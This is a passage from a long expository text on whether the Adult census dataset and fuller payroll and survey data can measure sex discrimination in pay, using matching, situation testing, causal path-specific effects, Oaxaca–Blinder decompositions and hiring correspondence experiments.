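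Men and women in Adult have fairly similar schooling, so holding education constant can't remove much of the income gap between them. In FairTest's subgroup of educated people, the gap was wider than in the whole dataset.

Žliobaitė and colleagues then applied their theory to classifiers. A decision tree trained without the sex column still showed bad discrimination. Massaging brought the total gap to zero, but when they treated marital status as the explanation, the remaining gap within marital groups favored women. Their own version, which relabels people separately within each group, brought bad discrimination close to zero and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. The exception was massaging with relationship as the explanation. This is probably another failure of overlap, since the method has to relabel both women and men in every group, and there are almost no women among the husbands.

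### With marriage and without it

In a last experiment, Žliobaitė and colleagues used several explanatory attributes at once. Matching on every combination would have left too few people in each group, so they used a clustering program to sort people into 5 to 16 groups with broadly similar records. They left out relationship, marital status and occupation to keep sex from influencing the groups indirectly. A decision tree trained on the original data now showed bad discrimination against women, which their local methods had to remove.

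HypDB kept marital status and found almost no gap, while this experiment dropped it and found one. Both choices are reasonable, since an analyst should compare people in similar circumstances, including marriage, but should also avoid using a covariate that stands in for sex, as marital status does.

In a survey of individual incomes, the two principles would give different but meaningful answers. The comparison would include any effect of marriage on men's and women's pay only if the analyst left marriage out of the covariates. In Adult neither answer is reliable, because the joint label inflates the gap when marriage is left out and hides it among spouses when marriage is included. Adding other covariates does not solve this, because no column in Adult records how much of a couple's income each spouse earned.

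### Situation testing

The methods described so far average over groups, but a court or regulator usually wants to know whether a particular person was treated unfairly. Investigators of housing and hiring discrimination sometimes use situation testing, in which they send out pairs of applicants who are alike except for sex or race and compare how they fare. In 2011 Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed a way to imitate this with recorded data. Salimi and colleagues list the 2011 paper among those that reported gender discrimination in Adult.

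For each woman with the worse outcome, the program finds the k women and the k men whose values in the other columns are most like hers. It then compares the share of each group that had the worse outcome. If the women's share exceeds the men's by more than a permitted margin, and the difference is statistically significant, it flags her as a possible victim of discrimination. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) ran the method with values of k from 15 to 250, a significance level of 5% and a margin of zero, and noted that 30 is a common number in tests with real applicants.

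On Adult, the outcome again depends on whether the comparison uses marital status. Suppose, for simplicity, that the nearest neighbors of a divorced clerk earning below the $50,000 threshold resemble the training file as a whole. With k = 30 and marital status left out, about 9 of the 30 men and 3 of the 30 women would be above the threshold, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would flag her. If the neighbors were limited to people without a spouse at home, about 3 of the men and 1 of the women would be above it, and the test would not flag her.

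The result also depends on k. With 250 neighbors of each sex, all without a spouse at home, about 22 men and 12 women would be above the threshold. The difference between the shares is slightly smaller than before, but with more people it becomes significant, so the program now flags her. Her real neighbors would also share her schooling, hours and occupation, so the numbers would vary from one woman to the next.

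Unlike exact matching, nearest-neighbor matching has the weakness of always finding a match. Exact matching on relationship discards a wife because no man has the value "wife". Nearest-neighbor matching counts that value as one mismatch with every man and picks the men who are closest on the other columns. If marital status is one of those columns, most of these men will be husbands, whose income labels probably describe two-earner couples, as hers does. Neither she nor the analyst gets any sign that the comparison is between households.

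A later version of the method, by Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), changes which men the program looks for. They argued that a woman's recorded characteristics may result from her sex, so she should be compared with men who resemble what she would have been as a man, perhaps with longer hours or a different job. On two classification tasks, this version found more cases than the standard test, even when the classifier met a strict causal definition of fairness. It needs a causal model of how sex affects the other columns. In Adult, men are about four times as likely as women to live with a spouse. A model fitted to these rows would treat that difference as an effect of sex, so the method would tend to compare the divorced clerk with husbands.

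## Causal models of sex and income fitted to Adult

A causal model like the one behind Alvarez and Ruggieri's situation testing lets an analyst separate the part of an income gap that passes through marriage from the part that passes through schooling or occupation. Matching is coarser because it can only hold marital status constant or ignore it.

### Causal graphs and paths

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one characteristic to another means that changing the first would change the second. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can cause itself.

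Suppose a graph for an imaginary town has five variables: sex, marital status, education, occupation and income. Sex has an arrow to each of the others. Marriage and education each have arrows to occupation and income, and occupation has an arrow to income. The arrows have these sizes:

- Compared with women, men are 20 percentage points more likely to be married and have half a year more schooling. They are also 10 points more likely to be managers than women with the same schooling and marital status.
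- Marriage raises the chance of being a manager by 5 points, and each year of schooling raises it by 10.
- Other things equal, managers earn $10,000 more than other workers, married people $2,000 more than single people, and men $1,500 more than women. Each year of schooling adds $1,000.

To find the effect along a path, multiply the sizes of its arrows:

| Path | Calculation | Effect on income |
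|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | | $1,500 |
| Sex → marriage → income | 0.2 × $2,000 | $400 |
| Sex → marriage → occupation → income | 0.2 × 0.05 × $10,000 | $100 |
| Sex → education → income | 0.5 × $1,000 | $500 |
| Sex → education → occupation → income | 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 | $500 |
| Sex → occupation → income | 0.1 × $10,000 | $1,000 |

The total effect of sex is $4,000, the sum of all six paths. It equals the difference between men's and women's average incomes, because nothing in the graph causes sex. The direct effect is the $1,500 on the first path.

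A path-specific effect sums the effects along the paths the analyst chooses. Someone who objects to the direct path and to both paths through marriage would call $2,000 of the gap unfair. Someone who also thinks employers unfairly promote men to manager would add the last path and get $3,000. Both use the same data, and choosing the paths is a moral or legal judgment.

### The formula for one path-specific effect

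When the outcome is a yes-or-no label, the analyst works with probabilities instead of multiplying arrows. In the same graph, the effect on the share above $50,000 along the direct path and the marriage paths is

effect = Σ P(above | man, m, e, o) × P(o | woman, m, e) × P(e | woman) × P(m | man) − P(above | woman)

where the sum runs over every combination of marital status m, education e and occupation o.

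The effect is how much the share of the town's women with incomes above $50,000 would rise if they married as often as men do and had the same chances of a high income as men with the same marital status, schooling and occupation. They would keep the schooling that women have, and their occupations would be those of women with the same schooling and marital status. Replacing P(m | man) with P(m | woman) leaves only the direct effect.

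Analysts can't estimate the effect along every set of paths this way, however many rows they have. Suppose an analyst objects to the path from marriage through occupation to income but accepts the direct path from marriage to income. The calculation would then require each woman to have a man's marital status when she gets her job and a woman's when she gets her pay, and no data contain such people. Researchers call marriage a "recanting witness" in this situation.

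### A graph learned from the data

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, used the PC algorithm to find the causal graph for Adult. The algorithm begins by linking every pair of columns, then deletes a link whenever the two columns are independent with others held constant. Zhang and colleagues reduced each of their eleven columns to two values to keep the running time manageable. They also sorted the columns by time, with sex, age, race and native country first, education and marital status second, and everything else last.

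They treated the direct path from sex to income and every path through marital status as unfair. The direct effect of being a man was 2.5 percentage points, and the effect through marital status was 17.5. They counted any effect above 5 points as discrimination, a threshold they took from British legislation of 1975. They therefore found indirect but not direct discrimination against women in Adult.

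The marriage counts in the training file alone nearly reproduce both numbers. If women had the men's marriage rate, while wives and other women kept their present chances of a high income, the share of women above $50,000 would rise by about 20 points. If women kept their own marriage rate but had the men's chances within each marital position, it would rise by 3 points, which is the matched gap weighted by the women's marital positions. The learned graph has eleven columns, but marriage accounts for nearly all of its result.

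The same method gave the opposite result on the Dutch census of 2001, where the outcome was a person's occupation. The direct effect of sex was 22 points, and the effect through marital status was 0.1 points. The countries and outcomes differ, so the comparison proves little by itself, but a spouse's salary can't change a person's recorded occupation the way it can change their income label in Adult.

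Zhang and colleagues made the smallest changes to the probabilities of a high income that brought both effects below 5 points, then generated a new dataset from the altered model. Classifiers trained on data generated this way were about 80.5% accurate. They report no accuracy for classifiers trained on the original data, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost. Žliobaitė and colleagues' local massaging was 76.8% accurate in the same test, about the same as always guessing "below", and left an effect of 27 points through marital status.

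The 65,123 rows in this experiment equal all of Adult plus a second copy of its test file, which should barely change the percentages. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) used the same number of rows and also used a learned graph, which it applied to divide Adult into subgroups. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points in one direction in 90 subgroups and in the other direction in 49.

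### Random walks on a graph of values

In *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015) built a graph of 92 nodes and 230 arrows. Each node is one value of a column, such as "female" or "executive". An arrow can run from one node to another only if the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely. The program then deletes arrows that add too little to the graph's fit with the data.

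To score a group, the program starts at the group's node and follows arrows at random, taking stronger ones more often, until it reaches "above" or "below". It ended at "below" in 98% of the walks from "female" and in none of the walks from "male".

These scores show which income label a group leans towards, but they exaggerate the lean and do not measure effects on income. The score for men is zero, for example, even though about 69% of the men in Adult are below the threshold. When the researchers clustered the nodes, "wife" fell in the low-income cluster, although wives in the training file are above $50,000 slightly more often than husbands. The links from "wife" to "female" and other nodes in that cluster probably explain this.

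Bonchi and colleagues let an analyst pick a node as a legitimate reason and count the walks that pass through it, rather than choosing unfair paths in advance. For men, 58.7% of the walks to "above" went through executive and managerial jobs. For women, 31% of the walks to "below" went through "other service" jobs. They built no fair classifier, so there is no change in accuracy to report. They also noted that Adult's positive and negative "decisions" are artificial, because they come from the income column.

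### Two studies with an assumed graph

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, drew the causal graph themselves. In it, sex affects marital status, marital status affects education, and education affects a group of job variables (occupation, weekly hours and class of worker). All of these affect income. Age and nationality are background causes. They also allowed for one unrecorded cause shared by marital status and income, and another shared by education and the job variables.

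Like Zhang and colleagues, they objected to the direct path and to every path through marital status. They estimated the combined effect as an odds ratio of 3.16, where the odds are the share above the threshold divided by the share below. A woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if her sex were changed to male and her marital status to what it would be for a man. The odds for women in Adult are about 0.12, and 3.16 times that is 0.39, which would put 28% of women above the threshold instead of 11%. This conversion is rough because the odds ratio compares women of the same age and nationality.

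Nabi and Shpitser then trained a model whose odds ratio had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05, and accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Always predicting an income below $50,000 would have scored about 76%. Accuracy fell so far because the constrained model ignores each person's actual marital status, schooling and job, and predicts from sex, age and nationality while averaging over the rest. Nabi and Shpitser thought this unavoidable because they regarded those columns as products of an unfair world. Deleting the sex column instead kept accuracy at 82%, but they rejected this because it leaves in place the effect of sex through marriage.

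Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, kept the same graph and unfair paths but tried to use more of the data on each person. Their model divides a woman's marital status into a part that depends on her sex and a remainder specific to her. It replaces the first part with the value for a man, keeps the remainder, works out the education and job that would follow, and predicts her income from these corrected values. The method does not calculate the size of the unfair effect.

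In practice, the remainder still contains information about sex if the model fits the data badly, so a penalty during training pushes the remainders of men and women to be similar. Before the penalty began, the correction lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. After 15,000 training steps, accuracy was 82.7% without the correction and 79.4% with it. After 20,000 steps, the corrected model's accuracy was 74.0%, which the researchers compared to that of a dummy classifier.

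### The estimates side by side

| Study | Graph | Paths called unfair | Effect of sex | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned, two values per column | Direct; through marital status | 2.5 points; 17.5 points | Not given; 80.5% |
| Bonchi and colleagues | Learned, one node per value | None chosen in advance | Scores of 0.98 for women and 0 for men | No classifier |
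| Nabi and Shpitser | Assumed | Direct and through marital status, combined | Odds ratio 3.16 (roughly 17 points) | 82%; 72% |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Assumed, with an added remainder for each corrected column | Same as Nabi and Shpitser | Not estimated | 82.7%; 79.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different units. Converted to percentage points, Nabi and Shpitser's estimate is close to 20, the sum of Zhang and colleagues' two figures. Some of the remaining difference comes from how each team simplified marital status. Zhang and colleagues reduced its seven values to two, while Nabi and Shpitser treated it as a number in a linear regression, although "widowed" and "divorced" have no natural order.

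Salimi and colleagues found a gap of less than 2 points in HypDB's matched comparison because they adjusted for marital status, while the causal studies found 17 to 20 points because they counted the effect through marital status as unfair. The two approaches largely agree about the data, since both found a direct effect of 1 to 3 points.

### Unrecorded causes and the order of events

The estimates depend on there being no important unrecorded causes. If people from wealthy families marry more often and also earn more, a model that leaves out family wealth will attribute part of the effect of wealth to marriage. This particular problem makes the split between 2.5 and 17.5 points unreliable, but not Nabi and Shpitser's combined estimate, which includes both the direct path and the marriage paths.

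Anything missing from Adult that affects both a person's job and income would bias both studies. Number of children and years of experience are obvious candidates. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) had the same problem with the 2015 round of the Current Population Survey, where men earned $7.91 an hour more than women. Most of the difference was between men and women with the same education and occupation. The paper treats the missing experience data as harmless because experience plausibly doesn't affect people's education or choice of occupation. That is reasonable for education but doubtful for occupation, because people often need years of experience to become managers.

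The causal graph also has to be right. Nabi and Shpitser drew an arrow from marital status to education, yet most people leave school before they marry. Researchers can't always tell from the data which way an arrow should point. As Bonchi and colleagues pointed out, a chain of causes from A to B to C produces the same pattern of independence as a chain from C to B to A, so researchers have to supply the order themselves.

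All four studies model occupation as a cause of income. In Adult, though, the recorded job is probably more recent than the income, so for anyone who changed jobs in between, the models treat a later job as a cause of earlier income.

### How selection creates a path through marriage

Sex at birth is close to random in a whole population, so comparing men with women is a little like comparing the two groups in a randomized medical trial. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) showed that this no longer holds when membership of a dataset depends on sex and its consequences.

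Their test for Adult uses only four numbers. Women were 50.9% of the US population and 33% of the rows, while men were 49.1% and 67%. A woman was therefore 0.475 times as likely as a man to be in the table:

(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

Selection into Adult must have distorted the comparison between men and women. Otherwise, every woman would have been 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been born a man, which is impossible because some women met all of Becker's conditions and were already certain to be included. Fawkes and colleagues concluded that the conditions for estimating path-specific effects do not hold in the Adult experiments of Nabi and Shpitser or of Chiappa.

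They mistook Adult for census data filtered by yearly earnings. The argument still holds if it is limited to the people surveyed, because an unmarried woman among them with a job and a taxable income was almost certain to be included in the dataset.

The earlier town, with 100 couples who each have a joint income of $55,000 and 200 single people who each earn $28,000, shows the problem. Half of the men and half of the women are married, so sex has no effect on marriage. Suppose the tax program puts the joint income on the husband's record in 90 couples and on the wife's in 10. Becker's conditions then leave 190 men, 90 of them married, and 110 women, 10 of them married. All the remaining married people are above the threshold, and all the single people are below it.

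A path-specific analysis of this table would find no direct effect and a 38-point effect through marriage. But nobody in the town has a personal income above $50,000.

Data on each person's own income could reverse the result for Adult. Suppose that 20% of husbands and 7% of wives are above the threshold, as in the earlier rough calculation. Suppose also that 60% of working men and 50% of working women live with a spouse, and that everyone else is as in Adult. The effect through marriage is then 0.2 points and the direct effect 8.5. The effect through marriage is nearly zero because the formula counts only the difference in how often men and women marry. If marriage lowers wives' pay and raises husbands', that appears in the direct effect, where a reader could mistake it for unequal treatment by employers.

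### The objection that sex is not a separable cause

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) challenges modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. Better data would not resolve this objection, because path-specific effects rely on modularity. Removing the arrow from sex to occupation while keeping the arrow from sex to income requires sex to be a trait that exists apart from both occupation and income.

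Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this misunderstands social categories, using religion as an example. Attending Sunday Mass and accepting the pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, just as two hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. They are not effects of being Catholic. One Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic. But if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday synagogue service, the word "Catholic" would change meaning, and a graph that treated the category as unchanged would be wrong.

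Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In the Berkeley admissions case, a causal graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and analysts often call that path fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, and is one of the reasons sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. In their view, holding department constant removes what needs discussion. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social group, which people could use to argue about which practices are wrongful, though the diagrams would not produce an estimate in percentage points.

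Adult's relationship column has separate values for wives and husbands. In 1994 a wife was by definition a woman, so her sex did not cause her to be a wife rather than a husband. The marital-status column gives both spouses the same value, but it is still unclear what it would mean for a woman in 1993 to be "married as a man", because marriage brought different expectations about children and paid work for men and women.

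### The case for path-specific analysis

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, had answered earlier critics of modularity by arguing that people can reason about an intervention even if they cannot carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the problem with social categories is conceptual, because the changed category would be a different thing with different effects.

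A more practical defense comes from the law. Nabi and Shpitser cite an American appeals court, which held in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different sex and everything else been equal. Zhang and colleagues similarly interpret their direct effect as the change in decisions if someone told the decision-maker that the applicants belonged to the other group, which would change only what the decision-maker believes. This interpretation works well for direct effects but does not help with the marriage path, and there is no decision-maker in Adult.

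Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim make the general case for causal models in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). Their premise is that a raw gap can result from several mechanisms at once, so they want measures of fairness that analysts can trace to particular mechanisms, with the assumptions behind each measure stated. Critics can then see what an analyst has assumed about sex and dispute a particular arrow in the causal diagram, though this doesn't settle what sex is.

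The objection is weakest when researchers audit a computer model. Barach's hiring audit, for example, measured the direct effect of sex on a model's output, and sex is a separate input to that model. Alvarez and Ruggieri's situation testing is more open to the objection because it also changes the columns that sex is supposed to affect.

### The same methods on newer census data

Plečko and Bareinboim have also applied their framework to government employees in the 2018 American Community Survey. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses a graph with only four groups of variables: sex, confounders (age, race and nationality), mediators (marital and family status, education and work), and the outcome (whether pay is above the median of $42,000). It splits the gap between men and women in that outcome into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious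 part due to the confounders.

Grouping the variables avoids having to decide whether marriage comes before education, but the indirect effect then combines the paths through every variable in the group. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) criticizes indirect effects in general for mixing explainable differences with unfair ones. In its hiring example, the path through education is acceptable and the path through hobbies is not. An analyst of the census data who objects only to the path through marriage would need a more detailed graph.

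*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) uses the 2018 data again to measure how much accuracy is lost when each effect is removed. The example is a hypothetical government tool that sets salaries for new employees. Removing the effects did not make the salary predictions more accurate, but a large reduction in discrimination, as the framework defines it, lowered accuracy only slightly.

*Distributional Random Forests* (2020) applies a causal graph to about a million full-time employees in the same survey, where the gap in median hourly pay was 17%. It compares a person's salary with the whole range of salaries of people of the other sex with the same characteristics.

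The 2018 survey avoids the marriage path that Becker's conditions created in Adult. But these analyses include only people with jobs, and whether someone has a job or works full time can depend on sex, marriage and children. Fawkes and colleagues' argument therefore also applies to them.

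## What fuller pay data and hiring experiments say about adjusted gaps

Analysts who hold marital status constant in Adult find almost no gap between men and women. Someone who trusted the income column could conclude that employers in 1993 paid the sexes alike, just as someone who found a large adjusted gap could conclude that they discriminated. Both conclusions rely on one argument, which has four premises:

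- The data measure each person's pay correctly.
- The data record every difference between men and women, apart from sex, that affects pay.
- No covariate is itself a result of discrimination.
- The data contain men who match each woman on the covariates.

If all four conditions hold, any gap that remains after matching must come from sex, because the men and women differ in nothing else. The Adult dataset clearly fails three of them, and probably the one about covariates too. Economists who study pay have much better data but still rarely call an adjusted gap a measure of discrimination.

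### Measuring pay

The survey behind Adult also asks about weekly earnings, and the official American pay gap is calculated from the answers. In 2025 the median woman working full time earned $1,089 a week, 82.1% of the median man's $1,326, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau (2026) put the ratio at 80.6% for the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it was about 84%, compared with 62% in early 1979, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026). The quarterly figures come from a sample and are not seasonally adjusted, so a three-point rise in six months is weak evidence that employers changed anything.

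Yearly earnings show a similar gap. Scripps News, using Census Bureau data, reported that women made 80.9 cents for every dollar men made in 2024 and that the ratio had fallen for two years in a row. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, gives 84 cents for 2025 among people who worked full time all year. All these figures are raw gaps among full-time workers, so they include pay differences between occupations, such as nursing and surgery.

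The Census Bureau's annual report, *Income in the United States*, still uses the March supplement from which Becker drew Adult. The report counts money income before tax, as people reported it, whereas Adult's label comes from a simulated tax return, which for married people covers the couple. The label therefore doesn't measure individual pay, and adding covariates can't fix that.

Survey answers also contain errors, since people forget bonuses or guess at a spouse's salary. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, avoided most of these errors by using a compulsory Swiss survey of about 37,000 workplaces, which usually copied the figures from their payroll systems. The survey covers 1.7 million employees, almost a third of all employees in Switzerland. They measured monthly pay converted to full-time hours, including bonuses and extra pay for night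 shifts but not overtime premiums. In the private sector, it averaged 7,793 francs for men and 6,266 for women in 2016, when a franc was worth about a dollar.

### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Most economists who study the gap split it in two with a method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. They fit one pay equation to the men and another to the women, then calculate what the women would earn under the men's equation.

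Take a company where men earn $12 an hour plus $1 for each year of experience, and women earn $11 plus 80 cents a year. The men have 10 years of experience on average and the women 5, so the men average $22 and the women $15. Under the men's equation, women with 5 years would average $17. The $5 between $22 and $17 is the explained part, which comes from experience. The other $2 is the unexplained part. In general, with a for starting pay, b for the raise per year and X for average experience,

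gap = b(men) × [X(men) − X(women)] + [a(men) − a(women)] + [b(men) − b(women)] × X(women)

The first term, $5, is explained. The other two are unexplained, with $1 from lower starting pay and $1 from smaller raises. Real studies use many covariates, and they usually use the logarithm of pay so that the results can be read roughly as percentages.

The split depends on which equation serves as the standard. If the company paid men by the women's equation, men with 10 years would average $19, and the unexplained part would be $3 instead of $2.

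In *The Gender Wage Gap*, Blau and Kahn (2017) applied the method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968 and so records the years people actually worked. Among full-time workers in 2010, women earned 79.3% as much as men. Adjusting for education, experience, race and region raised this to 82.1%. Adding occupation, industry and union coverage raised it to 91.6%, leaving 38% of the gap unexplained.

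Since 1980, women had overtaken men in schooling, and men's lead in experience had fallen from 7 years to 1.4. According to the summary of these results in *The gender pay gap in the USA* (Meara, Pastore and Webster, 2019), education and experience together explained about 27% of the gap around 1980 and only 8% by 2010. The share explained by occupation and industry rose from 27% to 49%.

The unexplained gap in 2010 was about 8% with occupation and industry held constant and about 18% without them. Better statistics would not show which figure to use, because that depends on how women and men came to work in different jobs.

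Blau and Kahn also found that the gap had narrowed more slowly among the highest-paid workers than in the middle or at the bottom. Adult's $50,000 threshold was well above most people's pay in 1993, so even with accurate individual incomes, it would mainly reflect the gap among high earners.

### Differences that the data leave out

No survey records everything that affects pay, and the missing items can make the adjusted gap too large or too small. Strittmatter and Wunsch had data on age, education, occupation, management position and years with the current employer, but not on total work experience. Women have less experience on average, and experience raises pay, so leaving it out makes the unexplained gap too large. The data also lacked information on children and on traits such as competitiveness.

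The CPS also has no column for experience, so Meara and colleagues estimated the probability that a person had a job at each age, given marriage, parenthood, country of birth, region and race, and added up the probabilities to get expected years of work. This is better than subtracting years of school from age, but it gives everyone in the same circumstances the same years of work, so a mother who never stopped working is treated the same as a similar mother who spent ten years at home.

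Other omissions make the gap look too small. If a manager hires women only when they are better than the men he would accept for the same post, equal pay within that post hides the fact that the women earn no more for being better workers. Women who expect low wages may also stay out of paid work, which raises the average pay of the women who remain in the data. Controlling for many covariates does not remove either problem.

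In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about Black employees' pay, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a regression can support a finding of discrimination without including every measurable variable. Leaving one out normally affects the strength of the analysis as evidence, and an employer can try to show that the missing variable matters.

Adult leaves out more than any of these studies.

### Women with no comparable men

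The Oaxaca–Blinder method always produces an answer, because an equation fitted to men can predict pay even for combinations of characteristics that no man in the data has. In *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, Ñopo (2008) replaced the equations with exact matching and divided the gap into four parts. Two are the explained and unexplained parts, calculated only for people who have a match of the other sex. The third comes from men without a match and the fourth from women without one.

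Suppose an airline has 100 male and 100 female employees. Twenty of the men are pilots earning $60 an hour, and no woman is a pilot. The other 80 men and all the women work in the office, where the men average $30 and the women $27. The average for all the men is $36, so the gap is $9. The pilots, who have no female counterparts, account for 20% × ($60 − $30) = $6 of it, and the office gap accounts for the other $3. An analyst who discarded employees without a counterpart would report only the $3, although the absence of women among the pilots may be the most important fact about the airline.

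Ñopo tested the method on Peru, matching only on age, education, marital status and migration. Even so, the lack of comparable people accounted for about 11% of the gap, according to Strittmatter and Wunsch. An earlier version of his paper, *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (2004), attributes about half of the unexplained gap to the best-paid fifth of workers.

In the Swiss data, comparable men run out quickly as covariates are added. Every woman in the private sector had a male counterpart when matched on management position, education and age. When the rest of the ten covariates that best predict men's pay were added, 55% of the women had no counterpart. With all the covariates, 89% had none, in a sample of more than a million people. In the public sector, 70% had none with all the covariates.

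Strittmatter and Wunsch then estimated the unexplained gap in 180 ways, combining five definitions of comparability, six estimators, three levels of detail in the covariates and the two sectors. Their preferred method groups women and men who match exactly on the most important covariates. Within each group, it pairs women with men who have a similar propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics is a woman.

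| | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| Unexplained gap, standard Oaxaca–Blinder | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Unexplained gap, preferred matching | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Women discarded by preferred matching | 39% | 20% |

The covariates are the same throughout, so the fall from 6.4% to 3.2% in the public sector comes entirely from the change in method. The smaller figure covers fewer women, so it isn't simply more accurate. The unexplained gap can't be estimated for the women whom the matching discards. The raw public-sector gap was 13.9% overall but only 4.5% among people with a counterpart on every covariate, so most of it involved women or men who had no match.

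Adult fails this premise too, as soon as an analyst matches on its relationship column.

### Covariates that discrimination may have produced

Suppose a restaurant owner hires only men for his expensive restaurant and only women for his cheap one, and pays everyone in the same restaurant the same. An analyst who controls for restaurant type would find no pay gap, or nobody to compare. In *Sex Discrimination in Restaurant Hiring* (1996), David Neumark, Roy Bank and Kyle Van Nort tested for a similar pattern by sending young men and women with comparable résumés to apply for jobs waiting tables in Philadelphia. At high-priced restaurants, a woman's chance of a job offer was about 40 percentage points lower than a man's. Servers at those restaurants also seemed to earn more than servers at cheaper ones.

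The type of restaurant is a mediator, and here discrimination links it to sex. Holding it constant removes that discrimination from the estimate. Economists call such a covariate a "bad control", and American lawyers call it a tainted variable. Job grade has the same problem if managers promote men faster, and so does occupation if employers turn women away from better-paid trades.

An analyst who refuses to adjust for hours or occupation makes the opposite mistake, attributing to employers the effects of workers' own choices. Meara and colleagues cite Solomon Polachek's argument that women who expect to leave work for a time choose occupations where a break costs less, and that these tend to pay less. They also cite a study of American business-school graduates that traced the growing pay gap between men and women to career breaks, weekly hours and differences in training. An employer does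 not discriminate merely by paying a woman who works 30 hours a week less than a man who works 50.

Even so, discrimination can influence people's choices. A woman who has watched her firm pass over its senior women has less reason to train for a senior post, and if she decides not to, the data will show a difference in training. Strittmatter and Wunsch describe their estimate as a measure of equal pay for equal work that takes individual choices as given, and they acknowledge that discrimination may have affected pay earlier, through education and career.

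Meara and colleagues reported the covariates' effects on pay as well as holding them constant. They used CPS samples of about 77,000 people from 2011–12 and 76,000 from 2017–18, covering at least 600 occupations and 250 industries. Before matching, part-time workers earned about 38% less an hour than full-time workers. After propensity-score matching, they earned 19% less in the first sample and 21% less in the second, or 14% and 16% less with a different matching method. Union members earned 13% to 14% more than matched non-members. Women were about twice as likely as men to work part time and slightly less likely to belong to a union, so holding both constant leaves out two reasons women earn less per hour. The pay penalty for being a woman and working part time was much larger than the penalty for being a woman alone.

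They also estimated the pay gap with and without controlling for occupation and industry. In March 2018, about half of either working women or working men would have had to change occupation for women and men to have the same distribution of jobs.

The covariates to control for depend on the type of discrimination alleged. The comparison should control for job and grade if a woman claims that her employer pays her less than a man who does the same job, but not if she claims that the employer kept her out of the man's job. Adult can't support either claim because it doesn't identify employers or record past promotions.

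### Experiments that vary only the applicant's sex

The jobs people hold depend partly on hiring, which researchers can test directly. In a correspondence experiment, they send employers fictitious applications, randomly assign each a man's or a woman's name, and count the replies. Because the researchers write the résumés and the names are unrelated to their contents, unrecorded differences cannot explain a gap in replies. Every employer can receive both kinds of application, so the researchers never lack comparable men. The treatment is also well defined, since the experiment changes only what the employer believes about the applicant's sex. This avoids much of the objection that sex is not a separable cause.

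For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The researchers found no significant average difference between men and women.

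But the gap between men and women varied widely among companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favored men and others favored women. If half of the companies favored men and half favored women, each by 2.7 points, the average would be zero although every company discriminated. About half of the variation was associated with industry.

Diana Roxana Galos and Alexander Coppock, in *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias* (2023), reanalyzed hiring experiments from 26 countries by occupation. A woman's name on an application reduced replies in occupations that men dominate, which tend to pay better, and increased them in the lower-paid occupations that women dominate. This pattern can lower women's pay even if men and women get replies at the same overall rate. If employers help sort men and women into different jobs in this way, an analyst who holds occupation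 constant removes part of employers' contribution to the pay gap.

*On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (2023), a second meta-analysis, by Michael Schaerer, Christilene du Plessis and colleagues, reached a partly different result. It combined 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 applications. Bias against women in male-dominated and mixed jobs shrank over time and disappeared or slightly reversed after 2009, while bias against men in female-dominated jobs stayed about the same. The results may differ partly because Galos and Coppock pooled old and new experiments. On either account, the discrimination against women that experiments could detect was probably greater around 1993 than it is now.

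These experiments stop at the first reply, before any employer has named a salary. They can't show who negotiates a higher offer, gets a raise or becomes a manager, and a gap of two percentage points in replies can't be converted into dollars an hour. Few senior jobs go to strangers who send in a résumé, so most of the experiments cover advertised jobs for people early in their careers. Pay gaps tend to widen later, particularly after people have children.

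James Heckman raised a subtler objection in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). Employers can believe that men's hidden abilities vary more than women's, even when their résumés are equal. If the résumés are a little too weak for the job, these employers will expect more of the men to be good enough anyway, so they will call more men. With stronger résumés, the same beliefs would favor women. Researchers who use only one quality of résumé could mistake this for a general preference for one sex. Acting on such beliefs is generally still illegal, but the size of the gap in callbacks would depend on the résumés as well as on the employers.

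### A company's audit and the tainted-variable dispute

Employers have data that surveys lack, including exact salaries, job titles, grades, performance ratings and starting pay. Many large companies use these data to audit their own pay. Google has done this every year, and its review for 2018 became well known because it led the company to raise many men's pay.

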